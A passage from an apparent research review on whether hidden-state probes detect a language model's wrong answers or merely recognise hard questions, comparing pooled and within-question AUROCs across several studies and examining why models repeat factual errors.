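The remainder is a rough measure. Subtraction assumes that the contributions of the two kinds of information to AUROC add up, but AUROC cannot exceed 1. On ParaRel the shortcuts alone reach 0.826, which leaves less room for anything else, and the remainder doubled when the domains were different. The result also depends on the embedding. Subtracting the score of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' OpenAI embedding on trivia would give a negative remainder for five of the six models. A larger embedding model may encode which people and places are famous,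 and it is debatable whether fame is a property of the question or a clue to what the tested model has learned.

The AQE also cannot separate the two targets. Seo and colleagues used the hidden state from before the answer because they wanted to study whether a model is aware of its own knowledge. Both the AQE and the remainder are therefore about the question. The AQE covers what someone could predict without knowing the model, and the remainder covers what is specific to the model.

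### The opposing test in FactCheckmate

Alnuhait and colleagues ran one experiment to test whether their detector was just classifying questions. They trained the same kind of network on word embeddings, which are the numbers a model assigns to each token before its first layer, without regard to context. If easy and hard questions differed in their vocabulary, this network should have predicted errors too. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, it was right only 52.3% of the time for Llama 2 7B, while the network that used hidden states from a deeper layer reached 72.9%. They concluded that question difficulty did not contribute to their results.

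The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Its input was the average of the embeddings of all tokens in a question, which discards word order. The network was trained on 1,400 questions, and with 300 test questions the margin of error is almost six percentage points either way. All the questions were about medicine, so the network could not use differences between broad subjects, which helped so much on ParaRel. On the competition problems that Lugoloobi and colleagues used, word frequencies did predict success.

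A more basic problem is that the hidden states for a question depend only on the prompt and the model's weights, so a network that uses nothing else can only classify questions. Recognising that a medical question is hard may take medical knowledge, in which case difficulty would show up in the deeper layers and not in the word embeddings. The test does show that vocabulary alone explains little of the result on this dataset. When the researchers added the word embeddings of the answer, accuracy rose to 63.9%. The words of the answer therefore helped to predict whether it was correct, which is weak evidence for the rival view.

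### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut asked how high a pooled AUROC could get if a score reflected only a problem's difficulty. He used 192,315 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated for 91,573 mathematics problems, published with grades by the Hugging Face Open-R1 team. Each solution's score was its leave-one-out pass rate, the fraction of the other solutions to the same problem that were correct. The score doesn't use the text of the solution or the problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other solution, so the score was 1 or 0. Its AUROC was still 0.873, with a confidence interval of 0.870 to 0.876. Published AUROCs for probes on reasoning models are between 0.79 and 0.95.

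If every problem has exactly two solutions, an AUROC of 0.873 implies that about 75% of the variance in correctness lies between problems and the remaining quarter within them. Let a be the fraction of correct solutions that score 1 and b the fraction of incorrect ones that do. The AUROC of a score with only two values is (1 + a − b)/2, so a − b is about 0.75. This difference equals the correlation between the labels of the two solutions, which is also the share of the variance that lies between problems.

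The result was similar on 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 answers each from Llama 3.3 70B, where the same kind of score had an AUROC of 0.917. The score is not a practical detector, because someone must first grade other answers to the same question. Its performance shows that difficulty could account for the published results, but not that it did, because those results came from other datasets and models.

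### An early probe tested within problems

Bulut therefore rebuilt a probe that Joey David had described in 2025. David reported that the probe predicted the final outcome from hidden states after four tokens of reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.84, but his study had one attempt per problem. Bulut used 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and 256 published attempts at each by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. He ran the text of the attempts through a compressed copy of the model to recover the hidden states, and kept all attempts at a problem on the same side of every split.

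With eight attempts per problem, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published figure. Bulut then tested the probe on all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. The within-question AUROC was 0.496 (confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527). This figure gives more weight to problems with more failures, but weighting every pair of attempts equally produced 0.515. Both results are indistinguishable from chance.

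The gap arises because those 22 problems account for 94% of all failures, so a probe can do well in the pooled comparison just by identifying them. The leave-one-out pass rate had a pooled AUROC of 0.981 on the same attempts.

However, attempts at the same question that begin with the same four tokens have identical hidden states up to that point, so no probe could tell them apart. Later positions are a fairer test. Bulut repeated the analysis at nine more points, up to 512 tokens into the reasoning, and the within-question AUROC stayed between 0.481 and 0.530. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 after 16 tokens and to around 0.55 further on. Bulut suggests that the hidden state at the latest token initially retains information about the problem, which fades as the reasoning continues.

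Because an ordinary probe may miss information that the hidden states contain, Bulut also trained one after subtracting each problem's average from the hidden states, and tested it on unseen problems. At four tokens it was still at chance, with an AUROC of 0.490. At 32 tokens it reached 0.556, with a confidence interval of 0.522 to 0.588, and at later points it was between 0.52 and 0.54. When Bulut shuffled the labels within each problem, the same procedure gave values from 0.47 to 0.54. Only the result at 32 tokens is clearly outside that range, and it is the highest of the ten results.

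Bulut also trained a separate probe for each problem. For three of the 22 problems, the probe worked well after four tokens, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92. These problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes gave an answer with hardly any reasoning. In such cases, the beginning of an attempt does reveal that it will fail. Bulut found no such early sign of failure for the problems that the model failed most often.

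In a separate experiment, which he planned in full before looking at the test data, Bulut tested whether 15 statistics from the first 512 tokens, such as the model's average uncertainty about the next token, would improve on the question-only baseline. The experiment used 89 MATH problems and two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. Adding the statistics raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, with a confidence interval for the change of −0.054 to +0.167. The test set had only 33 attempts, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one.

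Bulut's test with repeated attempts covers one small model and one kind of mathematics, at an unknown temperature. The compressed copy's most probable next token matched the text of the attempts about 91% of the time, so the recovered hidden states are approximate. Bulut does not claim that hidden states never contain information about the particular attempt, and expects that the result could differ in larger models, in other fields, or at points where the model has already stated a provisional answer. Even 512 tokens is early for a model that may write thousands. These experiments test whether hidden states early in an attempt predict if it will succeed, not whether a detector can recognize a wrong answer once the model has written it.

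### A late probe on factual questions

Xi and colleagues placed their probe at the end of the reasoning, on the last token before the final answer. They trained it on responses to 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on four sets of 1,000 factual questions, with ten responses per question at temperature 0.6. About a quarter of the questions were mixed. The table compares the probe's pooled AUROC with its within-question AUROC and adds two other scores. Answer frequency is how often the same answer appears among the ten responses, and stated confidence is the number from 1 to 100 that the model writes after its answer.

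| Model and questions | Mixed questions | Probe, pooled | Probe, within question | Answer frequency, within question | Stated confidence, within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 266 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 361 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 158 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
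| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 302 | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.773 | 0.585 |
| Ministral-3-8B, EntityQuestions | 175 | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.704 | 0.568 |
| Ministral-3-8B, NQ-open | 362 | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.630 | 0.521 |
| Ministral-3-8B, SimpleQA | 173 | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.533 | 0.487 |

The within-question figure is lower in every row, partly because it leaves out the questions that the model always or never gets right. Even so, on NQ-open, a correct answer outscored an incorrect answer to the same question only 59% of the time.

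Unlike the early probe, this one did better than chance on all four datasets with both models. On TriviaQA, which has the kind of question it was trained for, it ranked almost three in four pairs correctly. The result rules out the strongest version of the view, that detectors use no information about the particular answer. It supports a weaker version, that they use some but get most of their pooled score from other information.

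Across all mixed questions, the probe averaged 0.650 and answer frequency 0.637 for Qwen3-14B, while for Ministral-3-8B they averaged 0.637 and 0.669, respectively. These similar averages don't establish that the probe merely detects whether an answer is the model's usual one, because the two scores could be right about different pairs. To find out, Xi and colleagues would have had to combine the scores or test the probe where the most frequent answer is wrong. The probe also needs only the response it is scoring, whereas answer frequency needs ten responses.

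The two methods were also close when Xi and colleagues used them to choose an answer. With 32 responses from Qwen3-14B to each TriviaQA question, the response with the highest probe score was correct for 77.8% of questions and the majority vote for 77.1%. At least one of the 32 responses was correct for 87.9%. On NQ-open, the vote did better, at 49.2% against 45.8%, and at least one response was correct for 69.5%. The choice of layer made little difference on TriviaQA, where accuracy using the probe score ranged from 74.8% to 77.8% across the model's 40 layers.

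The same probe gave very well-calibrated probabilities. Its calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for Qwen3-14B's stated confidence. On EntityQuestions, which the probe was not trained on, the errors were 0.014 and 0.529, respectively.

Xi and colleagues used this to teach models to state the probe's score. They sampled 20 responses to each training question, replaced the confidence stated in each response with its probe score, and kept the first response whose wording fitted the new number. Then they trained the base version of the same model on 10,000 of these responses. In a second version of the experiment, they labelled each response with the average probe score of all 20 responses to its question, so the label didn't depend on which answer the response gave.

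The question-level labels worked better, lowering the average calibration error on the three datasets other than TriviaQA from 0.113 to 0.099 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.140 to 0.089 for Ministral-3-8B. Accuracy did not change, and the models separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as before. For this purpose, the differences between probe scores for the same question seem to have been mostly noise.

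The comparison provides little evidence about labels far from the question's average, because the selection of responses had removed most of them. Xi and colleagues first tried the responses with probe scores closest to the average, so the individual labels differed from it by only 2.5 points out of 100 for Qwen3-14B and 7.7 for Ministral-3-8B. The experiment shows that deviations this small are not worth keeping.

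A further comparison suggests that the probe captures the part of a model's success rate on a question that its hidden states encode. Xi and colleagues trained another model on the measured fraction of correct responses to each question. This fraction was closer to the true success rate than the average probe score was, but the model trained on it was worse calibrated on Qwen3-14B, with an error of 0.227 outside TriviaQA. Labels that kept the probe's ranking of the training examples but took their values from the measured fractions gave an error of 0.145, while the reverse combination gave 0.233. Their explanation is that a model can learn to predict the part of its success rate that its hidden states encode, but can only memorize the rest, which doesn't help on new questions.

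A probe score can therefore depend mainly on the question and still be far from the success rate. Xi and colleagues also asked Qwen3-14B each multiple-choice question four times, with the options in a different order each time. On questions where the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average score was still 0.67.

The probe produces its score before the model generates the final answer, so nothing in that answer can affect the score. This limits what the results can show about answers. However, the written reasoning often names the answer first, as in the City of Culture example, where the model wrote that it thought the city was York. The hidden state can then differ between a response that is about to answer York and one that is about to answer Glasgow. Xi and colleagues tried seven positions, including the last token of the answer and the average over all its tokens.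 They chose this one because its results were stable across models, datasets and temperatures, and always close to the best. They report within-question figures only for this position, so probes on the finished answer, such as the one Gekhman and colleagues trained, could do better within a question.

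## The view that detectors also read the particular answer

Once a model has written an answer, its hidden states depend on which answer it wrote. A probe that reads these states can score York lower than Glasgow, which a probe that reads the states at the end of the question cannot do. The best evidence that probes do this comes from experiments that compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

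### Ranking hundreds of answers to one question

Gekhman and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind on factual questions. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by K, the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher score. K is close to the within-question AUROC, except that a tie counts as zero and each distinct answer counts once, however often the model gives it.

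K depends on the scoring method as well as the model. For the Volvo B58 question, the paper's example has two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. With the same model, the probability of the answer ranks three pairs correctly (K = 0.375), P(True) ranks five (K = 0.625) and the probe ranks all eight (K = 1).

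Gekhman and colleagues call a scoring method external if it uses only the model's token probabilities and internal if it can also use hidden states. P(True) is external because it is the probability of a token. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal method's average K is higher than every external method's by a statistically significant margin.

The researchers asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 test questions each. The questions asked who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. Each has one unambiguous answer that is hard to guess. For each question, the researchers took the model's answer at temperature 0 and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. A larger model from another family graded the answers. When the reference answer was missing from the samples, which happened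 for 64% of questions, they added it to the list. They dropped about 8% of questions because every sample was correct.

Gekhman and colleagues also changed how the probe learns, because ordinary training rewards it mainly for separating questions. They chose 2,000 training questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero and paired each correct answer with an incorrect one sampled at temperature 2. Because each question had one correct and one incorrect answer, a predictor given only the question could do no better than chance on the training data. They did not test how much this change improved the results.

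The probe had a higher average K than every external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external method, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. This advantage averaged 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external method throughout and did especially well on Llama, so asking that model whether an answer is correct recovers much of what the probe finds.

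In the most surprising cases, a model got a question wrong in all 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked the added reference answer first. Cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1% make up 7.2% of questions. Chance is unlikely to explain this. The questions about spouses had more than 200 distinct answers each on average, so random scores would rank the reference answer first less than 1% of the time.

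The form of the answers could explain some of these cases. The correct training examples all matched the reference answer exactly, while the incorrect ones were high-temperature samples. A probe could learn to favour names in the reference database's format, and the added answers come from that database. In the Volvo example, the probe scored the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", at 0.465. It scored "Volvo", which is also correct, at only 0.080, barely above the 0.065 for the incorrect "BMW Group". One example can't settle this, but adding incorrect names from the same database to the list would test it directly.

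Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose one answer from the 1,000 samples. The table gives the average accuracy for the three models.

| Method of choosing | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.3% |
| Answer at temperature zero | 21.2% |
| Most frequent answer | 22.0% |
| Most probable answer | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added if missing | 32.0% |
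| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe beat the other practical methods by only 1.4 points, and a perfect choice would have gained another 20. For Gemma, which had the largest advantage in K, the probe's choice was correct 23.7% of the time, compared with 23.2% for the most probable answer. K can be high while the gain is small because a correct answer can outrank nearly all of several hundred incorrect ones and still rank below the one or two that are most plausible to the model. Most of the incorrect answers are rare, but K gives each of them the same weight as an answer that the model repeats hundreds of times.

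### Probing the words that matter

Where the probe reads the answer also affects the result. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues call such words the exact answer tokens, meaning the tokens that would change the answer's correctness if they were modified. They used a language model to find these tokens. They tested probes on four models and ten datasets, with one answer per question at temperature zero. The table gives AUROCs for three of the datasets: trivia questions, sentences that test for gender stereotypes (Winobias), and mathematics problems.

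| Model and dataset | End of question | Last token of the response | Exact answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

These figures are pooled, but the first column is a strong question-only baseline because it comes from the tested model's own hidden states. The probe on the exact answer tokens improves on that baseline by 0.06 to 0.23. For Mistral on TriviaQA, a probe at the last token does worse than one at the end of the question, so a researcher who tested only those two positions would have concluded that the answer adds nothing.

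The improvement does not prove that the probe assesses the answer. At temperature zero, the question fully determines the answer. By the time the model writes "Hartford", it has also done more computation on the question, and the results may be easier for a linear probe to read.

Orgad and colleagues therefore also held the question fixed, sampling 30 answers to each question and using the probe to choose one. They report that the hidden states can be used to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, in some cases even when the model often generates the wrong one. They also found that a probe trained on one task often fails on another that needs a different skill, so a probe trained on trivia answers apparently does not learn a general sense of what is true.

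### Programs that pass or fail their tests

A program can be graded by running it, whereas a factual answer usually requires a reference answer and a judge, either of which can be wrong. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* counts a program as correct if it passes all the available unit tests, which compare its output with the expected result. The study used mixed problems from a benchmark of simple programming tasks. For each of six diffusion models, the researchers averaged the hidden states over the program's tokens and projected them onto the probe's direction. The within-question AUROC at the best layer ranged from about 0.68 for Stable-DiffCoder to 0.82 for LLaDA-flash, the largest model.

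Failing programs may look different from passing ones, for instance by being shorter or less tidy. To control for this, the researchers made small changes to working code, such as replacing "<" with "<=". Some of the changed programs still passed the tests and others failed. A probe on DiffuCoder, a model with about 7 billion parameters, had AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two sets of such programs. The probe is well short of reliable, but style can explain little of its performance because the programs differ by only a character or two.

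The samples are small, with 392 programs from 52 problems in one set and 334 programs from 44 problems in the other. DiffuCoder's highest figure, 0.842, comes from 95 attempts at 19 problems. The study does not claim statistical significance, because its resampling procedures had known faults.

The probes also had no consistent advantage over the model's confidence. On the same 19 problems, a score based on DiffuCoder's average uncertainty about each token reached 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right like most language models, the probe reached 0.677 and the average log probability of the tokens reached 0.703. These results are good evidence that a model's computations contain information about the particular program, but that information may also be available from its outputs.

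The probe's direction also did not help to correct the code. DiffuCoder solved 15 of 30 problems without intervention, 14 when the researchers pushed its hidden states towards the passing side, and 5 when they pushed them the other way. Pushing towards the passing side may not have helped because failing programs need different repairs, and a direction that averages over many kinds of failure does not specify any one repair.

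### Two routes to a verdict

A probe that responds to the answer may be detecting that the answer doesn't fit the question, or it may be detecting something suspicious in the answer itself. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, a study from Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia, presents evidence that both happen. The study relies on attention, the part of each layer through which the hidden state at one token takes in information from earlier tokens. The researchers trained probes on 12 models and four sets of factual questions, then interfered with the flow of information in three ways.

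*Attention knockout* stops all later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, in every layer up to the one the probe reads. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the key words are "capital" and "South Carolina". In the study's terms, a case is question-anchored if the knockout changes the probe's prediction of whether the answer is correct, and answer-anchored if it does not. Blocking randomly chosen words of the question had a negligible effect.

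*Token patching* replaces the key words in a question with those from another question but keeps the original, correct answer. The answer no longer fits, so a probe that relies on the question should change its prediction. Predictions changed much more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones.

An *answer-only pass* runs the model on the answer without the question. Removing the question changed the probe's scores substantially in question-anchored cases but hardly at all in answer-anchored ones.

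The model also seems to know more about the question-anchored cases. Its accuracy was higher on them, and they tended to involve well-known people, places and things, while answer-anchored cases more often involved obscure ones. The researchers conclude that when a model has the relevant knowledge, its hidden states at the answer encode truthfulness mostly through information from the question. When it lacks that knowledge, the encoding depends on patterns in the answer.

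Some of this separation follows from how the study defines its groups. It sorts cases by whether the verdict flips under attention knockout, so the probe's scores are bound to move more in the group where it flips. The link with accuracy could also arise with just one mechanism. If removing the question pushed the probe towards "incorrect", only answers it first judged correct could flip, and those would be right more often than the rest. Token patching and the answer-only pass are separate interventions, but they also remove information from the question, so the same bias could affect them.

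The names of the pathways are also easy to confuse with the two targets. A question-anchored verdict can be entirely about the particular answer, since judging whether Columbia is right requires knowing the question. An answer-anchored verdict can reflect the question, because an answer full of obscure names indicates that the question was obscure. The answer can also repeat the question's subject, so removing the question does not always remove that information. In the study's example, the response to the South Carolina question goes on to mention the South Carolina State House.

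Distinguishing the pathways helped to build better detectors. A probe could predict from the hidden states which pathway applied, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 for three of the models. The researchers used this prediction to strengthen or weaken the attention from the answer to the question before the detector read the hidden states. On real search questions from the Natural Questions dataset, this raised the detector's AUROC for Llama 3 8B from 0.702 to 0.791. These figures are pooled, like the study's other detection results, so they don't show which of the two targets the detector predicts better.

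### Subtracting the question from the answer

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, remove part of the question's influence with geometry. Their method is called QAOD, for Question-Answer Orthogonal Decomposition. At each layer, it takes the hidden state at the last token of the question, h_Q, and the one at the last token of the answer, h_A. It then computes

v = h_A − (h_A · h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q

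The subtracted term is the part of h_A that points along h_Q, so v is at right angles to the question's hidden state. If hidden states had only two numbers, with h_Q = (2, 0) and h_A = (3, 4), then v would be (0, 4). The method selects the most informative layers and entries of v and trains a small neural network on them. A second version also trains the network on entries from h_Q.

The version with h_Q did best when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.901, compared with 0.874 for v alone. The order reversed when Yao and colleagues trained the detectors on three general-knowledge datasets and tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The table includes SAPLMA, an earlier probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the answer.

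| Model | SAPLMA | v alone | v and h_Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.592 | 0.722 | 0.710 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.568 | 0.756 | 0.653 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.553 | 0.767 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.636 | 0.775 | 0.743 |

This would be expected if ordinary probes learn which topics a model finds hard, since that knowledge is useful on familiar topics but misleading on new ones. Consistent with this, the part of the answer's hidden state along h_Q shifted most between the general and the biomedical questions, and v shifted least.

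In one of the paper's own comparisons, a detector that used only the question's hidden state reached 0.711 on BioASQ with Qwen3-14B, while one that used only the answer's reached 0.661. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 0.730 and 0.724. If the question's hidden state contained mainly topic-specific information, it should have transferred worst, so the advantage of v must have some other source as well. The main results also come from a single random seed.

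Yao and colleagues report only pooled AUROCs, so it is also unclear whether the method is better at identifying wrong answers to a given question. Part of the improvement could come from recognizing hard biomedical questions. For two answers to the same question, the method subtracts a multiple of the same vector from each hidden state. This cannot add information about which answer is right, although it may change what the detector learns to use. Much of the question's content can also remain in v, because the method removes only one direction per layer. Subtracting the average hidden state of several answers to the question, as the code study did, removes everything constant across those answers.

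### Weak results on a model's own answers

The main objection to this view is that probes do much worse when the wrong answers are ones the model itself often gives. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) first repeated the 2023 experiment that introduced SAPLMA. In that experiment, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell took short true statements and made false ones by inserting random values, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". They trained a probe, a small neural network, on the hidden state at the end of each statement and tested it on topics outside the training data. The repeat confirmed their result, with the probe right about 83% of the time at the best layer of Llama 2 7B.

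Servedio and colleagues then replaced the random values with plausible ones, chosen so that the model found the false statement about as probable as the true one. Accuracy at the best layer fell to 77%. Finally, they had the model write the statements, sampling ten answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1 and keeping only the questions it got right about half the time. The probe's average accuracy was between 56% and 59% for Llama 2 7B, depending on the layer, and between 56% and 58% for OPT-6.7B, an older model. Results on two other datasets were similar.

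This test isolates the per-sample target fairly well, because about half the answers to every question are correct and a detector that recognized only the question would be right about half the time. The result is closer to the others than it looks, since accuracy and AUROC use different scales. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 56% to 59% corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.58 to 0.63. For comparison, P(True) ranked 62% of same-question pairs correctly in the experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues. The result for sampled answers is therefore weak but roughly in line with other tests on frequent errors.

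Servedio and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the statement, after the complete answer, so reading too early cannot explain the low accuracy. Their probe should have had an advantage over Bulut's, which was near chance in the first 512 tokens of reasoning, and over the one Xi and colleagues placed just before the final answer, which did better than Bulut's. The last token may still have been a poor choice. On trivia, Orgad and colleagues gained 0.14 for Mistral by moving to the exact answer tokens, but only 0.02 for Llama 3.

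The dataset keeps each answer and its label but not the question, so the probe apparently read a sentence such as "Darth Vader's son is Luke" on its own. Leaving out the question may matter little, because the sentence repeats most of it. But if *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* is right, the question matters most for facts the model knows, and Servedio and colleagues chose questions the model knew something about.

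**Natural or constructed errors.** The fall from 83% to 77% to below 60% suggests that constructed errors make the task too easy. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, also obtained high figures with ready-made wrong answers. They computed a direction from 50 multiple-choice questions and used it to pick an option. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on school science questions, this method was right 61% of the time, compared with 41% for choosing the most probable option. The paper also circulates under a much more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its figures should be treated with caution.

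The results on code show that constructed errors are not always easier to detect. DiffuCoder's probe reached 0.842 on the model's own attempts and only 0.670 on programs with small artificial changes, although the two tests used different problems. How much a wrong answer differs from a right one may matter more than whether the model wrote it. Random atomic numbers differ greatly from the right ones, while a changed comparison sign or the wrong name a model gives most often differs very little.

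Servedio and colleagues kept questions on which wrong answers were about as common as right ones, and many of those wrong answers were highly plausible to the model. Gekhman and colleagues collected hundreds of distinct wrong answers per question, most of them rare, and counted each once, which makes a high K easier to achieve. This cannot explain why the probe had a higher K than the external methods, because both ranked the same pairs, but it is consistent with the probe's small advantage when it had to choose a single answer.

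**Similarity of the training questions.** Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four types of question. Servedio and colleagues used trivia from 14 quiz websites and always tested on a site that was not in the training data. They suggest that the variety of the questions may explain their result. Variety alone is not enough to explain it, since the probe of Xi and colleagues ranked 74% of same-question pairs correctly on TriviaQA with Qwen3-14B. That probe was trained on 10,000 trivia questions and used a newer and larger model, with the question included in the input.

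These differences all affect the results in the same direction, and the published comparisons change several of them at once. A new test could put the questions back in front of the answers that Servedio and colleagues collected and run the probe on the exact answer tokens. This would show how much of the probe's weakness comes from its input and how much from the errors themselves.

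## The view that repeated errors are often not ignorance

A model may have a low success rate on a question asked in a particular way and still have stored the answer, because it may answer correctly if the wording changes or if it can reason first. On the third view, many repeated errors involve facts that a model has stored but does not retrieve or apply. Someone with a perfect estimate of p(x) would still not know whether to look the fact up or rephrase the question.

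### Four reasons for a repeated error

A model may give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked Mistral 7B which insect Isle of Wight disease affects. The correct answer is the bee, but the model's answer was "the whitefly", which changed to "mosquito" when the prompt began with wrong answers to other questions. Changing guesses suggest that the fact is missing but don't prove it. A stronger test is to give the model a passage that contains the fact, cut off just before the answer, and see whether it completes the passage correctly.

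A model can pass that test and still fail to recall the fact when asked for it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use the band Oasis as an example. A model may correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name the famous band that played its first gig there.

A model may also state a fact correctly but fail to use it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and offer a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still choose Einstein, because its training text links him so strongly with relativity. Researchers identify this failure by checking whether the model correctly answers separate questions about the underlying facts.

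Finally, what the model has stored may be wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a model that answered aluminium every time when asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, which is magnesium. They found the same mistake on blogs, which may have been in the training data. A model with a false belief of this kind should give the same wrong answer both when it is sampled repeatedly and when the question is reworded. Repeated sampling alone is not enough to identify such a belief, since a model can repeat an error under one wording and avoid it under another.

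*When the Wrong Key Wins* estimates how common similar categories are, using a separate test of the model's abilities and repeated answers to each question. On TriviaQA, it attributes 47.6% of errors to wrong knowledge, 37.4% to missing knowledge, 11.2% to distraction by something in the prompt, and 2.4% to unstable reasoning. On deliberately misleading questions about scientists, distraction accounts for 34.7% of errors and wrong knowledge for 5.4%. The rules for assigning errors differed between datasets, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that on ordinary trivia, most errors occur because the model has no correct fact to retrieve.

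### Errors on questions a model can answer

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues first classified facts as known or unknown to each model. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with three worked examples in the prompt. For each question, they generated one answer at temperature zero and five at temperature 0.5, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. They classified a fact as known if all six answers were correct and unknown if none were. They set aside the remaining questions.

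In Simhi and colleagues' later *HACK* study, which used the same test, the models got all six answers right on about two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions and none right on about 30%. On Natural Questions, they got all six right on about a third of the questions and none right on just over 60%. Only 3% to 5% of questions fell in between.

Six answers are weak evidence about any single question. With a 95% confidence limit, five wrong samples are compatible with a success rate of up to about 45%. But if intermediate success rates were common, many more questions would have fallen in the middle group. Most questions that the model got wrong in all six answers therefore probably have success rates close to zero at this temperature.

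An error despite knowledge is a wrong answer to a question that passed this test, given under a different prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. When the prompt began with an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox". The 2024 study compared four kinds of prompt:

- Instructions to be truthful produced errors on 4% to 12% of the questions a model knew.
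- Requests for help written in the voice of some character produced errors on 4% to 13%.
- A story about a weak student taking a hard test, with spelling mistakes, produced errors on 4% to 14%.
- Three wrong answers to other questions, placed before the real one, produced errors on 11% to 24%.

Both studies then tried to repair the errors. In the 2024 study, adding another instruction to be factual corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, but 1% to 3% of the errors from apparent ignorance. *HACK* instead pushed the model's internal states toward correct answers, the same kind of intervention that failed to correct DiffuCoder's programs. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of the others.

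These differences support the classification, but they partly result from how it sorts the questions. The model had answered the questions in one group correctly six times out of six under another prompt, so almost any change of prompt might restore the right answer. It had failed on the other group six times out of six. The internal intervention is better evidence because it adds no facts and leaves the prompt unchanged, although it corrected only about one in five of the errors made despite knowledge.

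Simhi and colleagues next tested whether hidden states distinguish the two kinds of error. They trained a linear classifier on the state at the last token of the answer, using up to 1,000 examples each of correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. On TriviaQA, it chose the right category about 50% of the time for most prompts and 60% to 70% when the prompt contained wrong answers, compared with 33% by chance. When classifying only the two kinds of error, its accuracy sometimes approached 80%, compared with 50% by chance.

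The three categories contain different questions, so the classifier may partly be recognizing which questions the model can answer. Another result also suggests this: classifiers could predict errors made despite knowledge from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had answered. For these errors, the prompt may already have made the wrong answer likely.

*HACK* also measured how certain the models were when they made errors despite knowledge. It used the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. For each measure, the researchers chose the cut-off that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 9% and 43% of errors despite knowledge still counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

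On Natural Questions, the sets of high-certainty errors from different prompts overlapped by 13% to 41%, while random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 4% to 14%. High-certainty errors are therefore not just noise around the cut-off. Methods that withhold uncertain answers did well on errors in general and much worse on these, which is nearly true by definition because the researchers selected them for high certainty. Probes did almost as well on these errors as on others, which is more informative. Training a probe on extra examples of high-certainty errors improved results further, by 1% to 5% over existing methods.

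### Stored facts that larger models fail to recall

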